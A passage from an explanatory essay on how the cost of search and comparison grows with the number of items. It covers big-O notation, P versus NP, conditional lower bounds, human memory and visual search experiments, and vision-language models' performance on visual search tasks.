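# How the cost of search and comparison grows with the number of items, and what that means for limited minds

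## Orders of growth and what a fixed number of steps can cover

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much work a task takes and how that work grows with the size of the task. Some tasks take one step per item, such as looking for a name in an unordered list by reading the entries one at a time. Some take one step per pair of items, such as checking a stack of witness statements for any two that contradict each other. Others take one step per possible combination, such as finding the most useful set of things that will fit in a suitcase by trying every set. With five items, these tasks take 5, 10 and 32 steps, and the difference hardly matters. With fifty items, they take 50, 1,225 and about 10¹⁵ steps.

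This arithmetic applies to every reasoner with a deadline, whether it is a person, a language model (an AI system that produces text) or a hypothetical superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Their speeds differ enormously, but speed only determines how many steps they can take before the deadline. How many items those steps cover depends mostly on how the number of steps required grows with the number of items.

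### Steps, budgets and big-O notation

A step is one elementary operation by a reasoner. It may be a processor instruction for a computer, or a judgement that one job application is better than another for a person ranking them. A step budget is the number of steps a reasoner can carry out before its deadline. A machine that performs 10⁹ operations a second and has one second to answer has a step budget of 10⁹.

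The letter n stands for the size of the input, usually the number of items. Suppose a procedure needs 2n² + 30n + 500 steps. The n² term contributes only a fifth of the total at n = 10, but more than 98 per cent at n = 1,000, and its share keeps growing after that. Big-O notation keeps the dominant term and drops its multiplier, so this procedure takes O(n²) steps, read aloud as "order n squared". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines a function g(n) as O(f(n)) if there is some constant c such that g(n) stays below c·f(n) for every n beyond some starting size. Big-O is therefore an upper bound, and n is O(n²) as well as O(n). But n³/1000 is not O(n²), despite its small multiplier, because whatever the value of c, it exceeds c·n² once n is greater than 1000c.

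An order of growth is how the number of steps rises with n, ignoring constant factors. Growth is linear when the number of steps is proportional to n, quadratic when it is proportional to n², and exponential when it is proportional to a constant raised to the power n. Logarithms also appear often. The base-2 logarithm of n, written log₂ n, is the number of halvings it takes to reduce n to 1, which is about 10 for a thousand items and 20 for a million.

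Dropping the multiplier can make the slower method look faster at small sizes. A method that takes 20n steps is slower than one that takes 2n² steps until n reaches 10, and faster beyond that. This point is called the crossover size, the input size above which the method with the better order of growth is faster. It is often small, but it can be too large to reach in practice. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) puts it at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses or more for one recent algorithm in logic.

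### The largest input a budget can cover

The table shows the largest number of items that a reasoner can handle with a billion steps and with a thousand times as many. The step count 2ⁿ is the number of subsets of n items, and n! (n factorial, or 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) is the number of ways to order them.

| Steps needed for n items | Largest n with 10⁹ steps | Largest n with 10¹² steps | Gain from 1,000 times the steps |
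|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10⁹ | 10¹² | 1,000 times as many items |
| n log₂ n | about 40 million | about 29 billion | about 730 times as many |
| n² | about 31,600 | 1,000,000 | about 32 times as many |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times as many |
| 2ⁿ | 29 | 39 | 10 more items |
| n! | 12 | 14 | 2 more items |

These figures come from inverting the cost function T(n), which gives the number of steps needed for n items. The inverse, which Suchenek (2014) writes as Max(t) in a set of lecture slides, gives the largest number of items that t steps can handle. It is t for a linear cost, the square root of t for n², and log₂ t for 2ⁿ. Multiplying t by 1,000 multiplies the square root by about 32 but adds only about 10 to the logarithm, whatever its starting value. Extra speed therefore multiplies the manageable number of items by the full gain when the cost is linear, and by a root of the gain when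 the cost is a higher power of n. When the cost is exponential, it adds only a few items.

Suchenek proposes the slope of the inverse, Max′(t) = 1/T′(Max(t)), as a measure of how much a faster computer helps. If n items take n steps, a reasoner that has used a billion steps can add another item with one more step. If they take n² steps, the next item takes about 63,000. If they take 2ⁿ, going from 29 items to 30 takes more than 500 million steps, as many as the first 29 items took together.

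Constant factors do not change this pattern. *Growth rates*, a textbook chapter from ChalmersGU Data Structure Courses, compares a machine that can perform 10,000 operations in a given time with one ten times as fast. On the faster machine, a program that takes 10n operations can handle 10,000 items instead of 1,000, and one that takes 20n can handle 5,000 instead of 500. Doubling the multiplier halves the number of items, but both programs still gain tenfold. A program that takes 2ⁿ operations goes from 13 items to 16. If a machine could already handle 1,000 items with that program, one ten times as fast would handle 1,003.

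Changing the algorithm can save far more time than buying a faster computer. On 1,000 items, an algorithm with n² steps takes a million steps, and one with n log₂ n steps takes about 10,000. According to the same chapter, switching from the first to the second saves more time than buying the computer that is ten times faster when there are more than 58 items.

### A person with 14,400 comparisons

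A person who makes one comparison every two seconds can make 14,400 in an eight-hour day. That is enough to scan 14,400 items for one that fits a description, at one comparison per item. Sorting items from best to worst takes roughly n log₂ n comparisons with a good method, so the person can sort about 1,380 items in a day. Comparing every item with every other takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, which limits the person to 170 items. If the person has to try every subset, comparing each one with the best so far, the limit is 13 items, since 13 items have 8,192 subsets and 14 have 16,384.

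In ten such days, the person can make 144,000 comparisons. That is enough to scan 144,000 items, sort about 10,750, compare every pair among 537, or try every subset of 17. Trying every subset of 20 items would take 73 days, and 30 items would take about two centuries of working every day. People who face thirty options instead use heuristics, which are procedures that save steps by giving up a guarantee of the best or the complete answer.

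### Problems, algorithms and bounds

The figures so far describe particular methods, so they don't yet show that a task itself is hard. Complexity theorists separate a problem, which is a question about infinitely many inputs ("is this number prime?"), from an algorithm, which is one procedure for answering it. They define a problem's complexity as that of the most efficient algorithm for it, even if nobody has found that algorithm.

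Testing whether a number is prime shows why the distinction matters. The simplest method is trial division, which divides the number by every smaller number above 1 and checks whether any goes in exactly. The number of steps is proportional to the number being tested. But n is the number of digits in the input, and each extra binary digit doubles the range of numbers to try, so the steps grow exponentially with n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a 60-digit binary numeral can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. In 2004 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a test whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. Someone who knew only trial division might have concluded that testing large numbers was hopeless.

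The number of steps also varies among inputs of the same size. If the person with 14,400 comparisons is looking for one file among 14,400, the search may end at the first file. It takes about 7,200 comparisons on average if the file is equally likely to be anywhere, and all 14,400 in the worst case, when the file is last or missing. Most results in complexity theory are about the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. Typical inputs can be much easier, so we can't use a worst-case result to predict how many steps the next input will need, only how many some inputs will.

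An algorithm that solves a problem in n² steps sets an upper bound, because it shows that the problem needs no more than n² steps. A lower bound requires a proof that every possible algorithm needs at least a certain number of steps. The two bounds are equal for picking the best of n items by comparing two at a time. A person can go through the list comparing each new item with the best so far, which takes n−1 comparisons. Fewer are not enough, because every item except the best must lose at least once and each comparison produces only one loser.

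Such neat matches are rare. The textbook way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers (matrices) takes about n³ operations. Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.807 in 1969, and Coppersmith and Winograd lowered it to 2.376 in 1990. Over the next 36 years it fell by only about 0.005 more, according to computer scientist Bill Gasarch's list in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI found a method with exponent 2.25. These results are all upper bounds, so none of them ruled out a better method. In November, OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits, a model of computation that uses only arithmetic operations on the entries. Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had expected either a further improvement or a long wait without progress,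 rather than a proof.

### P, NP and NP-hard problems

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most proportional to a fixed power of n, even in the worst case. Theorists usually call these problems tractable, meaning that the number of steps needed to solve them stays manageable as the input grows. This convention is rough, because an algorithm that takes n³⁰⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time, but a billion steps would not be enough for it to handle even two items.

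NP (short for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial") is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026): find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, which the person with 14,400 comparisons a day could do in a little over three days. Finding a group by trying every possibility could take far longer, since even 1,000 users form more than 10²⁶³ possible groups of 300. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) explains that faster methods exist, but they only shrink the exponent by a constant factor, so it still grows in proportion to the size of the group.

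A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers prove this with a reduction, a fast procedure that turns any input of one problem into an input of another with the same answer. The friends problem is NP-hard when the size of the group is part of the question. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities, is also NP-hard, as is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. According to Fortnow, tens of thousands of problems in NP are equivalent in this way. Either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does, and nobody knows such an algorithm for any of them.

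Whether an efficient algorithm exists for NP-complete problems is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine", since a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, and theorists have no good way to do that. A commenter on the Computational Complexity blog replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months. The commenter added that Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres must once have looked just as hopeless, because its proof also had to cover every possible arrangement.

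Recent events give some support to each of them. In November 2026 Anthropic proved the counterpart of P ≠ NP for algebraic circuits, which compute by addition and multiplication. The field had long regarded such a proof as a major step. But general computation may be much more powerful than algebraic circuits, and Fortnow judges in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new technique cannot handle the difference.

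Knowing whether P equals NP would not be enough to determine which problems can be solved in practice. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so even if P ≠ NP, programs could still solve nearly all the inputs people care about. If P = NP, the polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems could be too slow to use.

### Limits that depend on a hypothesis

Few lower bounds on general computation have been proved. One common model is the Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each perform a simple logical operation. Chukhin reports that no one has proved, for any problem in NP, that the number of gates must grow faster than linearly. Theorists have therefore derived other limits from hardness hypotheses, which are unproved assumptions that a problem cannot be solved faster than a stated order. P ≠ NP is one such hypothesis. Others draw finer distinctions, such as whether a task that now takes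 n² steps could be done in n¹·⁹.

*Conditional Complexity Hardness* (2024) illustrates the derivation with an example due to Ryan Williams. It starts with a SAT formula made up of clauses that must all be true. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. If the variables are split into two halves, each half has only 2ⁿᐟ² assignments. Each half-assignment is then written as a row of digits, with a 0 for every clause it makes true on its own and a 1 for every clause it does not. Two half-assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both rows. Mathematicians call two such rows orthogonal.

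The logic problem is now a search for one orthogonal pair across two lists of N = 2ⁿᐟ² rows each. Trying all the pairs takes about N² steps, which is 2ⁿ again. But a method that found the pair in N¹·⁹ steps would solve the formula in about 2⁰·⁹⁵ⁿ. If no algorithm solves SAT that fast, then finding an orthogonal pair takes nearly N² steps. This is called a conditional lower bound because its proof assumes the hypothesis about SAT.

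A conditional lower bound is only as reliable as its hypothesis. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the hypothesis in this example, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). This did not refute the limit on orthogonal pairs, because the reduction runs only one way, and a fast algorithm for SAT does not give a fast algorithm for finding such pairs. As Fortnow stresses in *Computational Complexity*'s *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false. The orthogonal vectors hypothesis, which assumes that finding one orthogonal pair among n vectors takes nearly n² steps, is still open, though there is now one less argument for it.

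Few people expected this. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow acknowledged that nobody could be fully confident of assumptions as strong as SETH, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. As late as March 2026, *Universe Reduction for APSP* (2026) listed SETH among three "believable core assumptions" of the field, all of which had been disproved by the end of October.

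P ≠ NP has better support than these hypotheses had. Gasarch had explained why about two years earlier, in notes that appear in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many able people had failed to find the faster algorithm that would refute any one of them, and the same was true of P ≠ NP. But a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would also yield one for every problem in NP, and Gasarch found this the more convincing reason to believe P ≠ NP. The hypothesis about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, had no comparable support, because only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to it. 3SUM was thought to require about n² steps, but an algorithm with exponent 1.9992 has since been found. Gasarch suggests a new limit of about n¹·⁵, until an AI finds a slightly faster algorithm.

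## Finding one item: scanning, parallel search and indexes

A person looking for one file among 14,400 in random order has to scan them one at a time. A scan of n items takes (n+1)/2 checks on average if the item is there and n if it is missing. Changing the order of checking doesn't help when the file is missing, because any unchecked file might be the right one. To do better, the person must either arrange the files in advance or check many of them at once. Computers do both. Psychologists have run tests since the 1960s to try to work out what people do, and researchers now give AI systems the same tests.

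### Sorted lists, hash tables and what they cost

If the files are in alphabetical order, the person can open the middle one, see whether the name they want comes before or after it, and ignore the other half. Binary search repeats this until it finds the file or none remain. Each check halves what remains, so the number of checks is about log₂ n: at most 14 for 14,400 files and at most 20 for a million. No method that works only by comparing names can guarantee fewer. A check that misses has two possible outcomes, "earlier" or "later", so 13 checks can cover at most 8,191 files, while 14 can cover 16,383.

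A hash table computes an item's location from the item itself. The person might turn the letters of each name into a number from 1 to 14,400 and put the file in the drawer with that number. To find the file, the person repeats the calculation and opens that drawer. By chance, some drawers will hold several files and others none. If the calculation spreads the names as evenly as a random draw would, a search takes about 1.5 checks on average when the file is there and 1 when it is not. These averages stay the same as n grows, provided the number of drawers grows with it. In the worst case, every name leads to the same drawer and the person has to scan the files one by one.

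Content-addressed memory is hardware that compares a query with every stored item at once. It returns an answer in roughly constant time, but each item needs its own comparing circuit. The hardware still makes n comparisons for n items, so parallel search lets a reasoner take more steps in a given time without reducing the number of steps the task requires.

Sorted lists and hash tables are both indexes, and an index takes work to build. The table shows the work involved for 14,400 files. The last column applies when every search is for a file in the collection and filing one item takes as long as checking one.

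| Method | Steps to set up | Checks if the file is there | Checks if it is missing | Searches before the index pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 0 | about 7,200 on average | 14,400 | – |
| Binary search | about 199,000 | at most 14 | at most 14 | 28 |
| Hash table | 14,400 | about 1.5 on average | about 1 on average | 3 |

Scanning a collection of n items k times takes about kn/2 checks, while sorting it first and then searching takes n log₂ n + k log₂ n. The two methods break even when k is about 2 log₂ n, which rises only slowly as the collection grows. That is 28 searches for 14,400 files and 40 for a million, or about half as many if the file sought is never there. At two seconds per comparison, sorting the 14,400 files would still take nearly 14 working days. Someone with a single question about an unfamiliar collection gains nothing from an index, since building one means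 looking at every item at least once.

An index also needs upkeep. If the sorted files stand in a row of fixed places, adding one means shifting half the row on average, which is as much work as an average scan. A sorted row therefore saves no work if files arrive as often as people look for them. Computers avoid this shifting with search trees, which keep items in order and take about log₂ n steps to add one. Adding to a hash table takes a constant number of steps on average, including the occasional move to a table twice the size. But hashing scatters similar names, so it does not help find every name that begins with "Mac", and neither index helps someone who knows only the date on the file.

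### Scanning memory

People take longer to check whether a digit is among a few they hold in mind when they are holding more digits. In Sternberg's *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), eight students saw between one and six digits, each for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds after the last digit, they got a warning signal and then a test digit, and they pulled one of two levers to show whether it had been in the series. The average response time rose by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit, and a straight line accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation in the averages. A second experiment, in which six students kept the same set of digits for a whole block of trials, gave 38.3 milliseconds. Corbin and Marquer, in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, report that Sternberg later put the range at 35 to 45 milliseconds.

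Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at 25 to 30 a second. If they stopped at a match, they would need only (n+1)/2 comparisons on average when the digit was in a set of n, and response time would rise half as steeply with set size for "yes" responses as for "no" responses. The two slopes were almost equal, so people apparently go through the whole set even after finding a match.

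Sternberg pointed out that scanning the whole list can be faster than stopping at a match. Suppose that comparing two digits is fast and that checking whether a match has occurred is a separate, slower operation. Stopping early saves (n−1)/2 comparisons on average but requires (n−1)/2 extra checks, so it is slower overall whenever a check takes longer than a comparison. When the digit is absent, the search has to make every comparison anyway, so the extra checks only add time.

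### Searching a picture

How easily people find an object among others depends on what sets it apart. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) showed six people cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. All the letters except the target were brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition, the target was either a blue letter or an S, so a single feature distinguished it. In the other, it was a green T, which shared its colour with half the letters and its shape with the rest. Psychologists call this second task a conjunction search.

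When the target was present, each extra letter added 3.1 milliseconds to the feature search and 28.7 to the conjunction search. According to the fitted lines, people found a blue letter or an S among 30 letters in about 540 milliseconds and a green T in about 1,260. Confirming that there was no green T took 67.1 milliseconds per letter, a little over twice as long, which is roughly what we would expect if people scanned the letters and stopped at the target. The feature search also slowed, by 25.1 milliseconds per letter, when the target was absent. Treisman and Gelade suggested that when nothing stands out, people tend to look through the display anyway.

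Their theory is that the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation everywhere at once, but needs attention to join the features of each object, and attention moves from one location to the next. Two of the participants went on to do 1,664 trials searching for a conjunction of features, a green T, and their response times still rose linearly with the number of items, so practice had not given them a detector for that combination.

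Later experiments did not support such a sharp division. In *Guided Search 6.0*, Wolfe (2021) reviews evidence from the 1980s that people often find conjunctions faster than the theory allows, and explains why. When people search for a 2 among 5s and colour doesn't help, each item adds about 43 milliseconds if the 2 is there and 95 if it is not. If they know that the 2 is purple and only half the digits are purple, they can ignore the rest, and both times halve. Wolfe's model, Guided Search, therefore replaces the division between parallel and serial search with a continuum, from searches where features guide attention straight to the target to searches where they give no guidance.

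Guidance by colour changes only the multiplier on search time. If the target is purple and so are half the items, the search still takes time proportional to n, the total number of items. The time stops growing only when the number of items worth checking stays fixed as more are added, as it does when the target is the only item of its colour.

Wolfe also doubts that the search itself is either serial or parallel. The slopes suggest that attention selects a new item roughly every 50 milliseconds, yet recognising an object takes at least 150 milliseconds. Wolfe compares this to a car wash, where cars enter one after another but several are inside at once. *ATLAS* divides search into five modes, which differ in how widely attention spreads and what guides it.

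People do not reliably remember which items they have already rejected. Horowitz and Wolfe moved all the items on the screen every 100 milliseconds, so that nobody could keep track of them, and the search time added by each extra item did not change. A searcher with no memory of past checks needs n checks on average instead of (n+1)/2, since each check has a 1 in n chance of hitting the target. Forgetting therefore roughly doubles the number of checks, but the number still grows linearly. The searcher also never knows when they have checked every item. In Wolfe's model, people give up when an internal signal reaches a threshold, which falls after each correct "no" and rises after each miss. This is a heuristic, and people miss more targets in larger displays.

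### What a response-time line can reveal

Sternberg and Treisman both read a rising straight line as a sign of checking one item at a time, but Townsend (1990) explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that checking all the items at once can produce the same line. Suppose one comparison takes 40 milliseconds, so six in a row take 240. If all six instead begin together but share a fixed capacity, each runs at a sixth of the speed, and all six finish after 240 milliseconds. The two mechanisms take equally long for any number of items, so the line shows that capacity is limited but not how the mind divides it.

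Sternberg had ruled out only those parallel processes in which the comparisons do not slow each other down. In such a process, the response waits for the slowest comparison, so the average time still rises with n, though less and less steeply. If the comparison times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 milliseconds, the slowest of six takes 98 milliseconds on average, far less than the 240 needed to make six comparisons one after another. Sternberg's response times rose too steeply for this kind of process, but a parallel process with shared capacity fits them.

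Townsend regards a flat line as better evidence of parallel processing, since a one-by-one scan could not deal with 29 extra items in no extra time. But a flat line can also come from an index. A computer that makes one check at a time finds an item in a large hash table as fast as in a small one, because it arranged the items beforehand. Nobody has indexed a display that has just appeared on a screen, so some part of the visual system must have processed all of it at once. In Guided Search, that early processing only determines where attention goes first, so a flat line does not prove that anyone recognised thirty objects at the same time.

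Stronger tests of whether search is serial or parallel have given mixed results. Thornton and Gilden (2007) used displays with several targets and found that a parallel process with limited capacity fit many supposedly serial searches better, though some small displays seemed to require serial search. Townsend and Fifić applied newer methods to memory search and found strong evidence of purely serial processing in some people and purely parallel processing in others. If each item adds 40 milliseconds, a person can search about 25 items a second whether the process is serial or parallel, so the distinction doesn't affect how many they can search before a deadline.

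### Choosing a response

Response time grows much more slowly when people choose among responses they already know. In 1885 Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys, each assigned a numeral (1 to 5 for the right hand, I to V for the left), and lift the finger matching the numeral they saw. *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts how W. E. Hick later used these data and new experiments to show that response time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, N. Hick's formula used log(N+1), counting "no signal yet" as another possibility. The logarithmic relationship is called the Hick–Hyman law and is now commonly written T = T₀ + a log₂ N, where T₀ is the time taken to see the signal and move, and a is the time added by each doubling of the options.

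The value of *a* depends on how naturally the responses match the signals. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* gives an average of 27 milliseconds per doubling across nine studies of young adults. In the paper's own pilot experiment with six people, *a* was 31 milliseconds when they reached for the button that lit up and 68 when they reached for the one opposite. In Hick's 1952 experiments, it was about 200. When *a* is 27, going from two buttons to eight adds 54 milliseconds, whereas six more digits in Sternberg's task add about 230.

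Like Townsend's straight lines, the logarithmic curve could have more than one cause. The mind could be doing a binary search, ruling out half the options at each step. But *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* derives roughly the same growth from the amount of information needed to pick one of N options with few errors. A system that gathers information at a steady rate would therefore follow the law without halving the options.

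Practice may remove the effect of the number of options, as we would expect if people build an index from signals to responses, but the evidence conflicts. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites findings that the number of options makes no difference to well-trained people, while *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* cites sizeable effects that remained after 5,000 trials in one experiment and 15,000 in another. The law applies to people who already know which response goes with which signal. Someone reading an unfamiliar menu has to go through it item by item.

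### Vision-language models

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images as well as text. Researchers can show them the same displays they show people, but can learn little from the response times of a model that answers without reasoning first. Most vision-language models divide the image into a set number of patches and process them in a single pass. If a crowded display needs more steps than one pass allows, the model makes more errors instead of searching for longer.

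Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, asked three models which quarter of an image contained a two among up to 99 fives, or a five among twos. When the target had its own colour, GPT-4o was right 85 per cent of the time, and extra digits made no difference. When all the digits had the same colour, its accuracy fell as the number of digits grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost a little accuracy even in the colour search, and Llama 3.2 90B was poor throughout. Training GPT-4o on displays with at most 49 distractors improved its accuracy on displays with up to 99, but the number of distractors still mattered, as it had for Treisman and Gelade's participants after 1,664 trials.

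Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, compared models with people on a much larger scale, asking 1,250 people and three small Google models whether a picture of 4 to 256 objects contained a solid yellow square, or a solid yellow cube in the three-dimensional version. When the target had a unique colour, the models were wrong on fewer than 5 per cent of the pictures, however many objects there were. In the harder conjunction searches, they were wrong on 40 to 50 per cent of the largest displays, which is close to guessing. Across 18 combinations of task and dimension, the models tended to make more errors on the searches that took people longer, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

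People and the models made different errors. People were more accurate when the target was absent than when it was present, and they also took longer, except in the easiest searches. The models seemed to default to one answer. In the hardest three-dimensional search, they missed up to 79 per cent of the targets but were almost always right when there was none, and in another condition they tended to answer "present" whether or not the target was there.

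People also used colour in a way that the models did not. In one condition with 128 objects, the yellow square was hidden among 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares. In another, some of the distractors were blue circles, and only 42 were yellow circles. A person who ignores the blue objects has 65 objects to check in the first display and 43 in the second. The second condition was easier for people, as Guided Search predicts, but harder for the models. These results come from lightweight models with reasoning switched off. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) improved search among 20 to 50 objects by adding visual structure to the image, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on three-dimensional scenes from 0.80 to 0.86.

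Models that reason before answering can use more steps on a harder display. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that models generated while looking for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini were no more accurate than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 used about 5 more tokens for each extra letter when the target was present, and hardly any more when colour alone was enough to identify it. Token counts are only a rough substitute for time. Claude Opus 4.8 sets its own amount of reasoning and often answered correctly after only a few tokens, which leaves no record of how it searched.

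Wick emphasises one difference between GPT-5.5 and people. In the human data used for comparison, each item added 25.7 milliseconds when the target was absent and 9.2 when it was present. GPT-5.5 instead used more tokens per item when the target was present (5.0) than when it was absent (2.9). This difference may be specific to the task, because when GPT-5.5 looked for a black T among black Ls, it used 12.5 tokens per item when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, a ratio close to the human one.

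A clearer difference appeared with tilted and vertical bars. People easily spot a tilted bar among vertical ones, so they should also find it easy to tell when there isn't one. For both models, though, displays with only vertical bars were the hardest case. GPT-5.5 made no errors on them but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when all the bars were tilted and it had to rule out a vertical one. Claude Opus 4.8 barely reasoned and was right on only 51 of 100 displays, reporting tilted bars that weren't there. The wording may have contributed, since one question asked about a "tilted" bar and the other about a "vertical" one.

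## Comparing every pair

Someone looking for a particular file can judge each file on its own, but someone checking witness statements for contradictions has to compare them, because two statements may each look fine until they are read side by side. The simplest method is an all-pairs comparison, which compares each item with every other. Each of n items has n−1 possible partners, but multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice, so the method takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons.

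Comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons for 20 items, 499,500 for 1,000 and about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million. A person who makes one comparison every two seconds, eight hours a day, would finish the 20 items in just over six minutes, the 1,000 in about 35 days and the million in about 95,000 years. Ten times as many items need about a hundred times as many comparisons, so 10,000 items need 49,995,000. Each new item has to be compared with all the earlier ones, so the 21st item adds 20 comparisons and the 1,001st adds 1,000.

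Some questions about pairs can be answered without looking at every pair. A person can find duplicates, or count the pairs that share a label, in little more than one step per item. Other tasks need about n² steps because the answer can be a list of that many pairs. The uncertain cases are questions about whether any suitable pair exists. The answer is only yes or no, but for some of these questions nobody knows a method much faster than trying every pair.

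### Duplicates and totals

Suppose a person wants to know whether any number appears twice in the list 17, 4, 9, 4, 12. Comparing every pair takes up to ten comparisons. Sorting the list first gives 4, 4, 9, 12, 17, which puts any duplicates next to each other, so the person then needs at most four comparisons between neighbours. For a million numbers, sorting and then comparing neighbours takes about 21 million comparisons, and comparing every pair takes roughly 24,000 times as many. A hash table avoids the sorting by assigning each number to a drawer. Equal numbers always go to the same drawer, so the person compares each number only with those already there.

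Counting can be even easier. If five of ten files are red, three are blue and two are green, applying n(n−1)/2 to each colour gives 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 pairs with the same colour. The other 31 of the 45 pairs have different colours. One pass through the files gives the total for each colour, without comparing any two files. A similar shortcut adds up the products of all pairs of numbers in a list. For 2, 3 and 5, the products are 6, 10 and 15, which add up to 31. Squaring the sum of the numbers gives 100, subtracting the sum of their squares, 38, leaves 62, and half of that is 31. This takes one pass however long the list is.

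These shortcuts work because the question depends on a property each item has by itself, such as its value or colour. If every witness statement gave only the colour of the getaway car, a detective could sort the statements by colour and see at once whether they agreed.

Finding duplicates may still take slightly more than linear work. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that a Boolean circuit that detects duplicates among n items needs a number of gates that grows at least as fast as n times a power of log n. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the result was a step in OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication, and that two outside mathematicians pointed out its importance. Chukhin's statement that nobody had proved a faster-than-linear bound for any problem in NP is now out of date. In practice the difference is small, since log₂ n is about 20 for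 a million items.

### Answers that list pairs

Now suppose the person must list every matching pair. The list 4, 4, 4, 9 has three: the first and second items, the first and third, and the second and third. A list of 1,000 items, all of them 4, has 499,500 matching pairs, and any method needs at least that many steps to write them out. With sorting, the total is about n log₂ n steps plus one for each matching pair, so the task is still quick when few pairs match.

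The person could also report that all 1,000 items are 4, which is just as informative and far shorter. A table of travel times between towns usually can't be summarized this way, because any entry may differ from the others, so filling it in takes at least one step per entry.

Filling in such a table is called the all-pairs shortest paths problem, and the best known method takes longer than writing the table out. Suppose the direct road from A to C takes nine hours, but A to B takes three and B to C takes four. The fastest route from A to C then goes through B and takes seven. The textbook method considers each town as a possible stop and checks whether stopping there shortens the route between each pair of towns. With n towns, there are about n stops to check for each of about n² pairs, or about n³ checks. Writing out the answer takes only about n² steps, and researchers asked for decades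 whether the extra factor of n was necessary.

### The orthogonal vectors problem

Four people share a van from Monday to Thursday. In the table, 1 marks a day on which a person needs it.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To find out whether any two of them could share the van without a clash, we can treat each row as a vector, which is a list of digits in a fixed order. The inner product of two of these vectors is the number of positions where both have a 1, and the vectors are orthogonal when it is zero. Ana and Ben clash on Tuesday, so their inner product is 1. Of the six pairs, only Ana and Dev are orthogonal, so only they could share the van. Checking every pair among n vectors with d digits each takes up to d steps for each of n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is of order n²d.

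Sorting doesn't help here. Equal numbers end up next to each other in a sorted list, but orthogonal vectors can end up anywhere.

Short vectors can be compared faster. Four days allow only 16 different rows, so one pass could sort even a million people into 16 groups. That would leave at most 136 comparisons, including each group with itself. But every extra day doubles the number of possible rows. With 20 days there are about as many possible rows as people, and with 40 there are about a million times as many rows as people.

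The orthogonal vectors hypothesis is therefore about vectors somewhat longer than log₂ n digits. *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) gives an exact version for two lists of n vectors, where the pair must include one vector from each list. In this version, for every δ above zero, there is a constant c such that no algorithm can check for an orthogonal pair in n^(2−δ) steps when the vectors have c log₂ n digits. For a million vectors in each list, c = 5 means 100 digits.

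The constant matters because the best known algorithm, which Abboud, Williams and Yu published in 2015, saves less time as c grows. Chukhin reports that its exponent is 2 − 1/O(log c), which is below 2 for any particular c but approaches 2 as c increases. Refuting the hypothesis would take a method that runs within one fixed bound below n², such as n¹·⁹⁹ steps, for every c.

### Why the hypothesis is still open

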